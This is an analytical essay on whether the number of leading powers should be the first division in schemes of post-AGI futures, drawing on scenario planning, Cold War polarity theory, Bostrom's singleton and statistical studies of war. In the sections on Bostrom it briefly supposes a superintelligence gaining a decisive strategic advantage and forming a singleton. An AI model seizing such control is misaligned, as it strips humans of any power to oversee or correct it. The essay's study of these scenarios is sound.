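# Should Polarity Be the Main Axis of Post-AGI Scenario Schemes?

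## What does it mean to sort post-AGI futures by the number of powers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Researchers have described many futures that might follow, and some sort them with a scenario scheme, which divides futures by one or more features, called axes. The main axis, which makes the first division, is often polarity, the number of leading powers in a system. These schemes start by separating futures in which one power dominates from those in which several coexist.

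The first division in a scheme matters because it determines which futures are grouped together. Sorting by the number of powers puts a world democracy on the same branch as a world dictatorship, so readers will mostly notice the promise or danger of central power. If the scheme instead sorts by whether people can vote out their rulers, the world democracy is grouped with a loose league of a dozen democracies, and readers will mostly notice who votes.

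The starting point of such schemes is less precise than the label "post-AGI" suggests, because definitions of AGI differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. One requires only that AI do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while another requires it to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and applies the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. The AI systems of October 2025 could solve roughly half of them.

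After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man offered a definition or a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" a year before their remarks, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

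The upper end of the range matters most for polarity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a doctrine on which the first actor to build sufficiently powerful AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, and use it to neutralise every opponent. That argument depends on AI close to superintelligence. If AI only matches a typical accountant, there is much less reason to expect one power to pull far ahead of the rest.

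### One power or several

Writers on AI usually call the one-power extreme a singleton, a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

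The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would also count those values and their adherents together as one agency. A single moral code could have the same effect if it required its followers to favour one another, because outsiders would then gain by adopting it.

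A singleton can also contain many independent people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom even imagined a machine that enforces a few background rules so quietly that the inhabitants hardly notice it. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. He thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and the only property he ascribed to all of them was the ability to solve global coordination problems.

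A unipolar world requires only one leading power, which need not be strong enough to rule the rest. Scholars of international relations commonly describe the 1990s as unipolar, with the United States in the lead. Yet Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that could have destroyed the United States, so the United States could not prevent threats to its own existence and was not a singleton.

A multipolar world has several powers, none able to dominate, but writers differ on how many count as several. In international relations, "multipolar" usually means three or more powers, and a world with two is bipolar. AI writers often include two. The entry *Multipolar Scenarios* on the forum LessWrong covers any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which includes two rivals holding each other off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the name "Multipolar Strategy" for a plan of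 deterrence, nonproliferation and containment modelled on the Cold War, the textbook case of bipolarity. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses multipolarity more narrowly, to mean power and risk spread over many actors rather than a contest between two.

The same world can therefore carry different labels:

| World | In international relations | On LessWrong's definition | A singleton? |
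|---|---|---|---|
| Five powers of similar strength | Multipolar | Multipolar | No |
| Two evenly matched rivals | Bipolar | Multipolar | No |
| One leader whose rivals can still threaten it | Unipolar | Multipolar, since nobody has taken over | No |
| Many states that all follow one strict, self-enforcing moral code | Depends on the strength of each state | Unclear: is the code an agent? | Yes |
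| One world government with no rival in reach | No system of states left to count | Not multipolar | Yes |

The labels match at the top of the table but differ further down. A scheme that splits futures into "unipolar" and "multipolar" without further explanation has no place for the third row, which describes a world much like that of the 1990s.

### How scenario planners choose their axes

Sorting futures by axes is a technique from scenario planning. Planners write a small set of contrasting, plausible futures and test their strategies against each one, without claiming to predict which will happen. According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation took up scenario planning in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business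 in the 1970s.

In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) identify more than two dozen techniques for producing such a set. They regret that one of them, the two-by-two matrix, is so dominant that most practitioners have never heard of the others. Peter Schwartz popularised the matrix in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. According to a summary of his procedure by the management-training site Mind Tools, planners list the forces that bear on a decision, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and keep the top two or three. A force whose course is already settled cannot serve as an axis, because it would be the same in every scenario.

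In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde work through an invented case. A mining company sells rare-earth metals to makers of electric-car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years. Its planners collect driving forces, meaning anything that could affect that valuation, and cluster the forces that act on one another. They then give each major cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes. Sales of electric cars might reach 20 million or 100 million, and the interest rate might be −2% or 15%. If these two factors turn out to be the most uncertain, the planners use them as axes, combine their extremes into four quadrants, and write a story for each.

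The choice of axes is the weak point in this approach. In his handbook *Using Scenarios*, Thomas Chermack describes how Pierre Wack, the planner behind Shell's scenarios, drew his first matrix in 1968. Its axes were the availability of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil regime. No notes survive to explain why he picked them.

Later planners have had more steps to follow but not much more guidance on the crucial one. Derbyshire and colleagues complain that the literature hardly explains what "most uncertain" means or how to measure it. In an example they borrow, a woman expects a close match between two tennis players she knows well, so she gives each a 50% chance. She also gives 50% to each of two players she has never heard of, though she has far less evidence for that estimate. Derbyshire and colleagues would rank factors by the weight of the evidence and build the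 axes from those with the least.

Polarity after AGI is very uncertain, since nobody has seen a world go through AGI. But almost everything else about such a world is equally uncertain, so uncertainty makes polarity eligible to be an axis without ranking it above the other candidates.

Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that planners of the same school read the 2×2 matrix in two ways, and that the method is harder than its reputation suggests. As *Using Scenarios* illustrates, the "grid" reading treats each axis as a yes-or-no choice, while the "frames" reading treats it as a scale from less to more. Polarity can be read either way, since "Is there a singleton?" is a yes-or-no question and "How concentrated is power?" is a matter of degree. An author who switches between the two questions will sort the same future differently from page to page. The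 handbook also warns that absolute labels tend to produce one good scenario, one bad scenario and the status quo. Similarly, an author who labels the ends of the polarity axis "tyranny" and "balance" builds a verdict into the axis.

Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) argue in *N-Factorial Scenarios* that most scenario axes are not true distinctions, which have two sides that exclude each other and together cover every case. For example, one published matrix of digital futures sets laissez-faire policy against a more active state, although many other regimes exist, such as central planning. Roth and colleagues would split such an axis into separate either/or questions. The matrix's two axes would then become four questions, which combine into sixteen possible worlds instead of four.

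Under their rule, the polarity axis is a true distinction if it is framed as "singleton or no singleton", at least in principle, because every world either has a single agency at the top or lacks one. Framing it as "unipolar or multipolar" makes it a false distinction, since this omits the world in which states have collapsed and so no power leads, and the world in which nobody is left to hold power.

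Other critics question how much the axes help the people who use them. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, relay the charge that the method produces a "flatland" of futures, in which planners carry today's ideologies forward without examining them. *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) reports ethnographic fieldwork among professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. Theorists recommend the axes as a way to bring divergent views together, but people at the institute variously saw them as a backbone, a building scaffold or a foundation. Unlike a foundation, a scaffold comes down once the walls stand, so an author may use polarity as a scaffold, to think up futures they would otherwise have missed, without holding that it is the most important thing about those futures.

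### Five tests of a main axis

An axis used for the first division has to do more than one side of a matrix, because every later distinction is made within the categories it creates. Five tests show how well an axis can fill this role. No axis is likely to pass them all cleanly, so it is fair to judge polarity against rival axes, such as whose values prevail or whether people keep their influence.

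The most basic test is reliability, meaning that two careful readers with the same description of a future should place it on the same side. The true distinctions of Roth and colleagues are a minimum here, and the scenario guide from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, likewise tells planners to make the ends of an axis clear and specific. With polarity, "power" is harder to define than "one" or "several". Bostrom's quiet machine and his shared moral code would both count as singletons, even though either would leave a world that looks plural to its inhabitants.

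A scheme can sort futures cleanly and still be unhelpful, like shelving books by the colour of their spines. To pass the resemblance test, futures on the same side of the line should also be more like one another than like futures across it in what matters: whether people survive, how well they live, how free they are and who decides. Bostrom's examples of singletons include both a world republic and a world dictatorship, which seems to count against polarity. The defence has to rest on the coordination ability that he says all singletons share, and it succeeds only if much of what people care about follows from that ability.

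The causal test is whether the feature produces the differences between futures or is a by-product of something else. Scenario planners already require driving forces to be causes, and they have a rough check for whether two of them are independent. Roth and colleagues quote the scenario planners George Wright and George Cairns, who say that if any of the four combinations looks implausible, the two factors are not independent, and the team should merge them and look for another. For example, if slow, evenly shared AI progress seems incompatible with one dominant power, then polarity and the speed of progress are linked, and polarity may be little more than a consequence of speed. The check doesn't show which factor drives the other, so an advocate of polarity would still need an argument for that.

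Durability is rarely a problem for a business, because its planners fix a date at the outset. The mining company looked only five years ahead. Futures after AGI have no natural end date, and a world with four powers in 2050 and one in 2080 is both multipolar and unipolar. Bishop and colleagues distinguish scenarios that describe an end state from those that describe a chain of events. An end state is easy to label by polarity, but polarity may change several times over a chain of events. The durability test is therefore whether a future keeps its place on the axis for as long as the sorting needs to hold.

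The last test is leverage, or whether anyone can act on the axis. Companies do not usually apply this test to their scenarios, which by the usual definition concern events in the outside world. Shell's French planners, for example, could only prepare for a change in the oil regime. Schemes of post-AGI futures have a wider audience, which includes the governments and AI companies whose decisions will help to settle how many powers there are. Polarity does fairly well on this test because people already propose policies aimed directly at it. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts its multipolar plan with a proposal to concentrate AI development in a single government-led project that seeks a global strategic monopoly. Whether either policy would work is a separate question, but polarity passes the test only if there is at least some prospect that one of them could.

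## How did polarity pass from Cold War theory to AI?

Polarity theory took shape during the Cold War. The idea of a balance of power, in which states resist a rising neighbour, is older, and the Hoover Institution traces it back to Thucydides in an undated essay. Polarity theory makes the bolder claim that the number of leading powers does more than anything else to determine the character and stability of an international system. Writers on AI later borrowed the language of polarity, but they changed what they counted, what they wanted to explain and what they meant by "one power".

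### The atomic monopoly

William T. R. Fox, an American scholar of international relations, coined the word "superpower" in a 1944 book about the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. A year later, only the United States had the atomic bomb. In October 1945 George Orwell foresaw a few "monstrous super-States" dividing the world among themselves by controlling the new weapon, and referred to a "cold war", according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Origins Genealogy of the term*.

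The American nuclear monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In those four years people could seriously discuss putting the world under a single authority, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes two ways of doing it. One was preventive nuclear war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, supported it at times, and so did John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory. The other was an agreement, the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have ceded its nuclear capacity to an international agency under the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused because it and its allies could expect to be outvoted there.

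Even if the plan had succeeded, the agency would have fallen well short of a singleton, because it would have controlled one technology and left taxes, territory and ordinary armies to the states. Still, the proposals of 1945–46 were about the choice between one power and several, which also interests most AI writers. Once there were two nuclear superpowers, scholars turned to the choice between two powers and many.

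### Kaplan's six systems

The political scientist Morton Kaplan set out six types of international system in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), which gave this discussion its framework. The economist Kenneth Boulding reviewed the book in *Theoretical systems and political realities* (1958) and noticed that Kaplan's types resemble the market types in economics textbooks.

| Kaplan's system | Who holds power | Boulding's market comparison |
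|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | A small group of states, roughly equal in strength | Competition among many or few firms |
| Loose bipolar | Two giants with loose blocs around them, and some neutrals | Oligopoly |
| Tight bipolar | Two blocs and no neutrals | Duopoly |
| Universal | A world body strong enough to prevent war between states that still compete | Cartel |
| Hierarchical | A world body that has absorbed nearly all the states, leaving one nation | Monopoly |
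| Unit veto | Every state, however small, can destroy any other | No clear equivalent |

Kaplan's hierarchical system is the closest thing in Cold War theory to a singleton. The rules of his balance-of-power system work against a singleton forming. States stop fighting rather than eliminate a major power, and they restrain anyone who promotes a supranational principle of organisation. Boulding complained that Kaplan never explained how states come to accept such rules.

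Boulding's main objection was that Kaplan had left out the forces that determine how large a state can grow. In a market, firms stay small if large ones are hard to run, and take one another over if running a large firm becomes easier. Boulding thought states behave the same way. Large organisations mostly fail through breakdowns in communication, so better communication favours larger states, and cheaper ways of delivering weapons make small states harder to defend. He suspected that by 1958 only a world state might be viable.

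If he was right, the number of powers is largely a by-product of technology. Polarity would then fail the causal test for a main axis, because a scheme based on the costs of running and attacking large organisations would start from an earlier cause. An advocate of polarity could reply that the number of powers, once settled, has large effects of its own. Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument of that kind.

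### Two powers or many

Waltz made his case for a two-power world in a 1964 essay, "The Stability of a Bipolar World", and gave it a theoretical basis in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The book defines a political system's structure by whether anyone rules over its units, whether the units do different jobs, and how power is spread among them. Waltz argued that nobody rules over states and that every state does the same basic job of looking after itself. That left only the spread of power to vary, and he measured it by counting the great powers, so the count came first in his theory.

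In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz explained why he expected two powers to keep the peace better than five. When several powers have similar strength, they depend on their allies, so the most reckless ally can draw the others into war. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because its partner's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, by contrast, Britain and France tried to commit the United States to their seizure of the Suez Canal, but the United States could oppose them at little risk because its security hardly depended on theirs.

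When there are only two powers, each also knows exactly whom to fear. Each reacts to whatever the other does, and neither can leave the problem to a third. When there are five, each may hope that another will deal with an aggressor, and the aggressor may hope that the others will fail to unite. Waltz thought that German leaders had counted on the others failing to unite before both world wars.

He admitted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he thought miscalculation, the typical fault of a world with many powers, was worse. Overreaction leads to unnecessary weapons spending and perhaps some limited wars, while miscalculation can let events escalate into war between the great powers. His case depends heavily on that comparison, so it is weaker wherever overreaction does serious harm.

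Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, reached the opposite conclusion, expecting wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. In a two-power world, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, so each comes to see the other as a general enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue is often an ally on another, which makes hatreds harder to sustain.

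They supported this with simple arithmetic. Each of N powers can deal with N − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Five powers make ten pairs. A power that divides its attention equally can give each rival a share of 1/(N − 1), which is a quarter when there are five powers.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention available for each rival |
|---|---|---|
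| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

Deutsch and Singer then supposed that a state must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before it drifts into an arms race or a war. If the minimum is 30%, three powers could each give one enemy enough attention to fight it, but five that spread their attention evenly could not.

The argument depends largely on the threshold. If the risk of war between two powers instead fell in proportion to the attention they give each other, it would drop from p in a two-power world to p/(N − 1) in a world of N powers. Multiplying by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, gives an expected pN/2 wars. That is p with two powers and 2.5p with five, so adding powers would produce more wars, though each pair would fight less often. Even with a threshold, powers would have to keep dividing their attention evenly, and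 a frightened state is unlikely to do so. Waltz accepted that attention gets divided but thought this was how powers come to miscalculate.

Deutsch and Singer noted that their model left out any radical change in the effectiveness of weapons, the kind of change many people expect from advanced AI. They also didn't think a world of many powers would last forever, because powers eliminate one another over time. In Italy, for example, the number of city states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to ten by 1527. They hoped that having several powers would give humanity time to find a better basis for world order.

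Scholars have since tested both theories against the record of wars, but the debate shaped the field regardless of which side was right. Waltz disagreed with Deutsch and Singer about the best number of powers, though all three agreed that the number was what mattered. In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Legro observed that his colleagues commonly assumed they should examine the effects of polarity first, then use lesser factors to explain whatever polarity could not.

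The vocabulary of polarity took time to settle. Bordachev (2024) points out in *In Chase of Vanishing Poles* that Kaplan never wrote of "unipolar" or "multipolar" systems, since in physics poles come in twos. As late as 1984, Wayman defined a unipolar system in *Bipolarity and War* as one in which no states are hostile enough to fear each other. Today's meaning of "unipolar", a world with one superpower, spread after the Soviet collapse. Politicians then took up the words, and in 1997 Russia's president Boris Yeltsin and China's leader Jiang Zemin signed a joint declaration on a multipolar world. Bordachev favours an end to American dominance, but he thinks scholars should drop the idea of poles because it has become a slogan.

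### Herman Kahn's scenarios

Post-AGI scenario schemes also descend from a different branch of Cold War thought. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, wrote imaginary accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and develop. Nobody had experience of such a war, so he used these accounts to find out which plans made sense. He called them scenarios, a word from the film industry. Shell's planners, including Pierre Wack, later built on his approach.

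In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described a "standard world", which continued existing trends without great surprises, and grouped variations on it by whether the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered. A world with five powers could belong to any of the three groups. Polarity was already familiar to strategists, but Kahn, the most prominent scenario writer of the period, did not use it as his main axis.

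AI writers have combined Kahn's scenario method with Waltz's variable, polarity, though either can be used without the other. In 2025 RAND, where Kahn had worked, published a set of scenarios about AGI and the balance of power.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom, who gave AI writers the concept of a singleton, was interested in the survival of humanity. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that technologies such as nanotechnology and machine intelligence might determine whether humanity has a future. That same year he published informal remarks on singletons, which he wrote up in his 2005 note.

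The note's five references are one of Bostrom's own papers, K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security, Robin Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, and Robert Wright's book on the growth of human cooperation. Gubrud's paper, first given at a conference in 1997, contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". The note doesn't cite Kaplan, Waltz, Deutsch or Singer, which suggests that Bostrom didn't build on their arguments, though he may have read them.

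Bostrom took "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He uses "multipolar" once in the note, without defining it, when he warns that creating a singleton by force would be risky in a multipolar world whose other members have significant power. Drawing on Wright, he also thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city states, nation states and international organisations. Boulding had reached a similar conclusion in 1958, based on communication and the cost of war.

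Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the vocabularies together. He devoted a chapter to multipolar scenarios, in which several superintelligent agencies compete, and used "unipolar" for an outcome in which one superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and forms a singleton. He also drew an example from the Cold War. According to a 2020 blog summary of the book, Bostrom held that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War and could have formed a singleton, but that the moral, economic, political and human toll of a nuclear war of conquest was too high.

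The American advantage in that example may not have been decisive. The United States had only a few bombs in the first year, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army. If the advantage wasn't decisive, the example is weak evidence of whether the owner of a superintelligence would hold back. Either way, Bostrom took words and history from the Cold War, but very little from the theories that explained why the number of powers should matter.

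### What changed on the way

Waltz's theory takes states as its units and simplifies each one into a single actor that wants to survive. In his review of Kaplan, Boulding mocked popular talk in which "America" and "Russia" act out dramas of love and hatred, and he praised Kaplan for looking inside the state. In AI writing the powers may be states, companies or AI systems, and LessWrong's definition of a multipolar scenario mentions AIs before other agents. Arguments about states don't automatically apply to such a mixture. The attention argument, for instance, depends on governments having a limited number of diplomats and ministers, and AI could supply both in large numbers.

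The outcome that writers want to explain has also changed. Waltz asked how the number of great powers affects the frequency of war. For Deutsch and Singer, a system was stable if most of its members survived, large wars did not occur and no nation became dominant. By that definition, a peaceful world government would not count as stable. Bostrom cares about where civilisation ends up in the very long run, including how it uses the resources of space, so he can regard the same government as a possible success. He also thought that a singleton might be "perpetually stable".

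The meaning of "one power" changed the most. In international relations, a unipolar world, like that of the 1990s, still has no government above its states. Waltz (2000) wrote that changes of polarity had large effects throughout the international system without transforming it. Bostrom's singleton would transform it by ending the absence of a world government, which Waltz had assumed to be constant. The question of how many great powers there are would then no longer arise.

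Cold War theorists therefore had little to say about how the spread of power relates to whether anyone governs. Their dispute was about two powers against many, and most AI writers count both as multipolar, so it doesn't settle the matter. Anyone who cites Waltz in favour of a multipolar AI future is relying on an argument for exactly two powers, which Deutsch and Singer would consider the worst number.

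### The Cold War frame in the AGI race

Writing on the race between the United States and China to build AGI has stayed closer to the original theory, since its main actors are usually states and its main concern is war. The blog post *From Technical Goal to Geopolitical Weapon* (2025) called the race the new Cold War and traced it to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. This probably overstates Bostrom's influence, since the two countries had other reasons to compete. Writers use the Cold War comparison more carefully when they draw questions from it about deterrence, surprise attack and arms control.

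*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects answers to such questions from experts on AI and international relations, and the experts disagree. Sarah Kreps, like Waltz, fears miscalculation most. She argues that states face the greatest danger during a long period before AGI when none of them can tell how far the others have got, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because rivals who hurry cut corners on safety and security. If he is right, Waltz's view that miscalculation is worse than overreaction no longer holds, because an overreaction that once led to unnecessary missiles could now lead to a catastrophic accident.

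Arms control fits AI less well than deterrence does. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but the military and civilian uses of AI often look identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out. Inspectors would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. In Boulding's comparison, cartels correspond to Kaplan's universal system. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would be much weaker than that system, because it would set standards for military AI but have no power to prevent war.

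James Fearon most directly challenges the idea that AGI could produce a single ruler. He argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or defend perfectly against them. The attacker couldn't rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off computer networks. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. On this view, AGI might bring back the unipolar world of the 1990s but not create a singleton. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, which would resemble Kaplan's unit veto system more than any system defined by its number of great powers.

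Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike may still attack the rival's AI facilities to prevent it.

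## Did the number of poles explain war and peace?

Waltz, Deutsch and Singer argued about polarity from general reasoning and a handful of historical cases. A proper test needs a long record of wars, alliances and national strength. Singer later led the Correlates of War Project, which compiled such a record from 1815 onwards, and political scientists have used it for decades to look for effects of polarity on war. They have found several, but these often contradict one another, partly because scholars disagree about what a pole is.

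### The statistical tests

Michael Haas ran one of the earliest tests in *International Subsystems* (*American Political Science Review*, 1970). He divided the history of Europe, Asia and Hawaii into periods, coded each by polarity, and compared them using two older catalogues of wars. He concluded that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars.

Haas's result is hard to interpret. Periods with more poles tended to have more wars, but they also tended to have more member states, and more states means more pairs that could fight, whatever the number of poles. Haas also ran a factor analysis, which groups variables that rise and fall together, on all 68 of his variables, and his polarity codes played no significant part in any group. He gave more space to another technique, partly because it does not "bury the relationships one seeks to discover". His preference for the technique that shows the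 result makes it less convincing.

Wayman, whose 1984 study covered the major powers from 1815 to 1965, suspected that Haas had mixed up power and alliances. A system is bipolar in power if two states are far stronger than the rest. It is bipolar in its alliances if the states are packed into two hostile blocs. Europe went through all four combinations in about fifty years:

| Europe | Power | Alliances |
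|---|---|---|
| Between the First World War and Hitler's rise | Multipolar | Multipolar |
| Second World War | Multipolar | Bipolar |
| Early 1950s | Bipolar | Bipolar |
| Early 1970s | Bipolar | Moving towards multipolar |

Wayman measured power by the share of all major-power capabilities that the two strongest states held, and he called the system bipolar when that share exceeded half. To measure alliances, he counted each bloc whose members all had defence pacts with one another as one pole, and each major power outside any bloc as another. He then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers, so five powers with three in a single bloc make three poles and score 0.6. He took readings roughly every five years and added up the nation-months of war in the five years that followed. Two countries fighting for a year make 24 nation-months.

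The polarity of power and the polarity of alliances were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, and they related to war in opposite ways. Power was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the major powers' wars began in those years, slightly fewer than expected by chance. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars that began under bipolar power were small. Multipolar alliances looked safer, at least in the twentieth century, when the amount of war tended to fall as alliances became more multipolar (the correlation between the two changes was −0.56).

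Wayman concluded that Waltz could be right about power while Deutsch and Singer were right about alliances. The safest arrangement would then be two dominant powers with loose alliances around them. But the alliance finding did not hold in the nineteenth century, when looser alliances were followed by more war. Wayman guessed that rising hostility had led states then to leave their blocs and seek new allies before they fought, but he had no data on hostility to test this.

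Wayman's dividing line for power is also somewhat questionable. The number of major powers fell as low as four. If four powers are equal, the top two hold exactly half of the capabilities, so a slight inequality would make the system "bipolar". A system in which one power has 60% of the capabilities and four rivals have 10% each would also count as bipolar, though most people would call it unipolar. Wayman reported that the link between power and the size of wars weakened somewhat with other cut-offs. Even his strongest correlations left more than half of the variation in war unexplained.

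Four years later, in *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988) studied European crises from 1816 to 1965, combining the incentives of individual leaders with the structure of the international system. The results on incentives were encouraging, but the number of poles, the distribution of power and the tightness of the blocs did not seem to influence the risk of war.

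This is weaker evidence against polarity than it seems. Major-power wars began in only six of the 140 years for which they had complete data, too few to fit one of their models, which had more variables than observations. They also used "polarity" as Kaplan, Deutsch and Singer did, not as Waltz did. In Waltz's sense, they noted, the only bipolar period since at least the time of Napoleon was the one after 1945, and a single case leaves very little to test.

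Later work has not settled the matter. Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, applied five measures of polarity to wars between 1816 and 1992 and found initial support for the idea that more poles go with longer wars, the reverse of what Haas had concluded. Ted Hopf compared Europe in 1495–1521 with Europe in 1521–59. Polarity changed between these periods, but according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Hopf found that the frequency of war stayed roughly constant. He thought the balance between attack and defence explained the frequency of war better than polarity did, because that balance had hardly changed either.

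### What counts as a pole?

Counting poles may itself be part of the problem. Mansfield (1993) argued in *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* that a count of poles ignores inequality among the leading powers and leaves out major powers that are not poles. He recommended also using concentration, a measure from the economics of markets that reflects both the number of major powers and how unequal they are. Suppose one system has five powers with 20% of the capabilities each, and another has one power with 60% and four with 10% each. Both have five major powers, but the top two hold 40% of the capabilities in the first system and 70% in the second.

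In an earlier test, *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield 1992) found an upside-down U in the relation between concentration and the frequency of war, with wars most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both extremes. A test for a straight-line relation can easily miss such a curve, which may explain some of the null results. The curve would also be awkward for a scenario scheme, because the two ends of the axis would resemble each other more than the middle, at least in how often wars start.

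Scholars who count alliances have not agreed on a method either. Wayman compared eight published indicators of alliance polarity and found that some moved in opposite directions. The 1950s were the most bipolar decade since the Napoleonic Wars by his own measure, but one of the four most multipolar by Bueno de Mesquita's. Bueno de Mesquita had counted clusters among all states, so a cluster of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 had the same weight as NATO. With ten other clusters in the world, adding that one raised the number of possible pairings from 45 to 55.

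Measuring national power is no easier. The most widely used index, from the Correlates of War Project, includes population and steel production. According to *Assumption Testing* (2023), a report by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the index puts China ahead of the United States as early as the 1990s, when few observers would have agreed. The political scientist Michael Beckley instead multiplies a country's total output by its output per head, which leaves China far behind.

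In 1993 the political scientist Harrison Wagner raised the more basic question of what distinguishes a world of two poles from a world of many. The economic figures in *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* show why the answer isn't obvious. In 1937 the United States had 35% of world manufacturing and the Soviet Union about 14%, yet scholars usually call that period multipolar. In 1948 Soviet output per head was 18% of the level in the richer Western countries, close to Latin America's 16%, yet scholars call the years after 1945 bipolar. The article measures polarity by military power and treats economic strength only as the means of sustaining it. In support, it cites Wagner's point that people considered the Cold War over only when Mikhail Gorbachev gave up military control of Eastern Europe, long after the Soviet economy had begun to decline.

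Charles Glaser would instead leave military forces out of the measure, because states build them from more basic resources such as wealth and population. The choice matters most when a rich state decides not to arm.

Scholars disagree, for example, about the polarity of the system in 1919. The United States had emerged from the First World War as the strongest country, but it soon brought its soldiers home. The Stimson Center points out that three analyses describe the system that year in three different ways: unipolar, balanced multipolar, and unbalanced multipolar, meaning that a few of the several powers clearly lead. One likely reason is that some scholars count factories, which suggests one dominant power, and others count armies and commitments abroad, which suggests several.

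Recent writers disagree just as much about the present. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* classifies today's world as unipolar, while the Stimson Center says it is entering unbalanced multipolarity. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes it as tripolar, with China, Russia and the United States as the poles, and Peter Toft sees a move towards a new bipolar world. Polarity therefore does poorly on the reliability test. If specialists with full records classify the same year differently, readers of a short story about 2060 are unlikely to do better.

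### Legro's three objections

Legro (2011) made the broadest challenge to the importance of polarity in *Sell Unipolarity?*. He reviewed a volume in which leading scholars had looked for the effects of American dominance, and found that their explanations mostly relied on other factors. He advised scholars to rely less on polarity but not to abandon it.

He complained that polarity seems to matter little compared with other causes. For example, William Wohlforth had argued that the great powers have not fought one another since 1991 partly because a clear leader leaves little room for rivalry over status. But they did not fight one another during the Cold War either, so nuclear weapons or changed attitudes to war, which both periods share, may be the better explanation. Similarly, a theory based only on power would predict that European states would join forces against the United States,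 the stronger superpower, after 1945. They sided with it instead because they feared Soviet intentions more.

Joseph Grieco had already concluded more bluntly, in a critique of Waltz that Legro quotes, that there are no solid scholarly grounds for thinking that polarity systematically influences the likelihood of war. Glaser stated his view in the title of a 2011 article, "Why Unipolarity Doesn't Matter (Much)".

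Legro also objected that polarity often results from states' choices. The United States could have tried to dominate the world after 1919, 1945 and 1991. It withdrew after 1919. In 1945, with the only nuclear weapons and about half of the world's output, it built alliances and international institutions. In the 1990s it did little to remake those institutions. Legro thinks American ideas about the world explain these differences better than American power does. In the 1930s Germany became a pole largely because its government chose to rearm rapidly. If he is right, explanations of war should begin with the choices that produced the poles.

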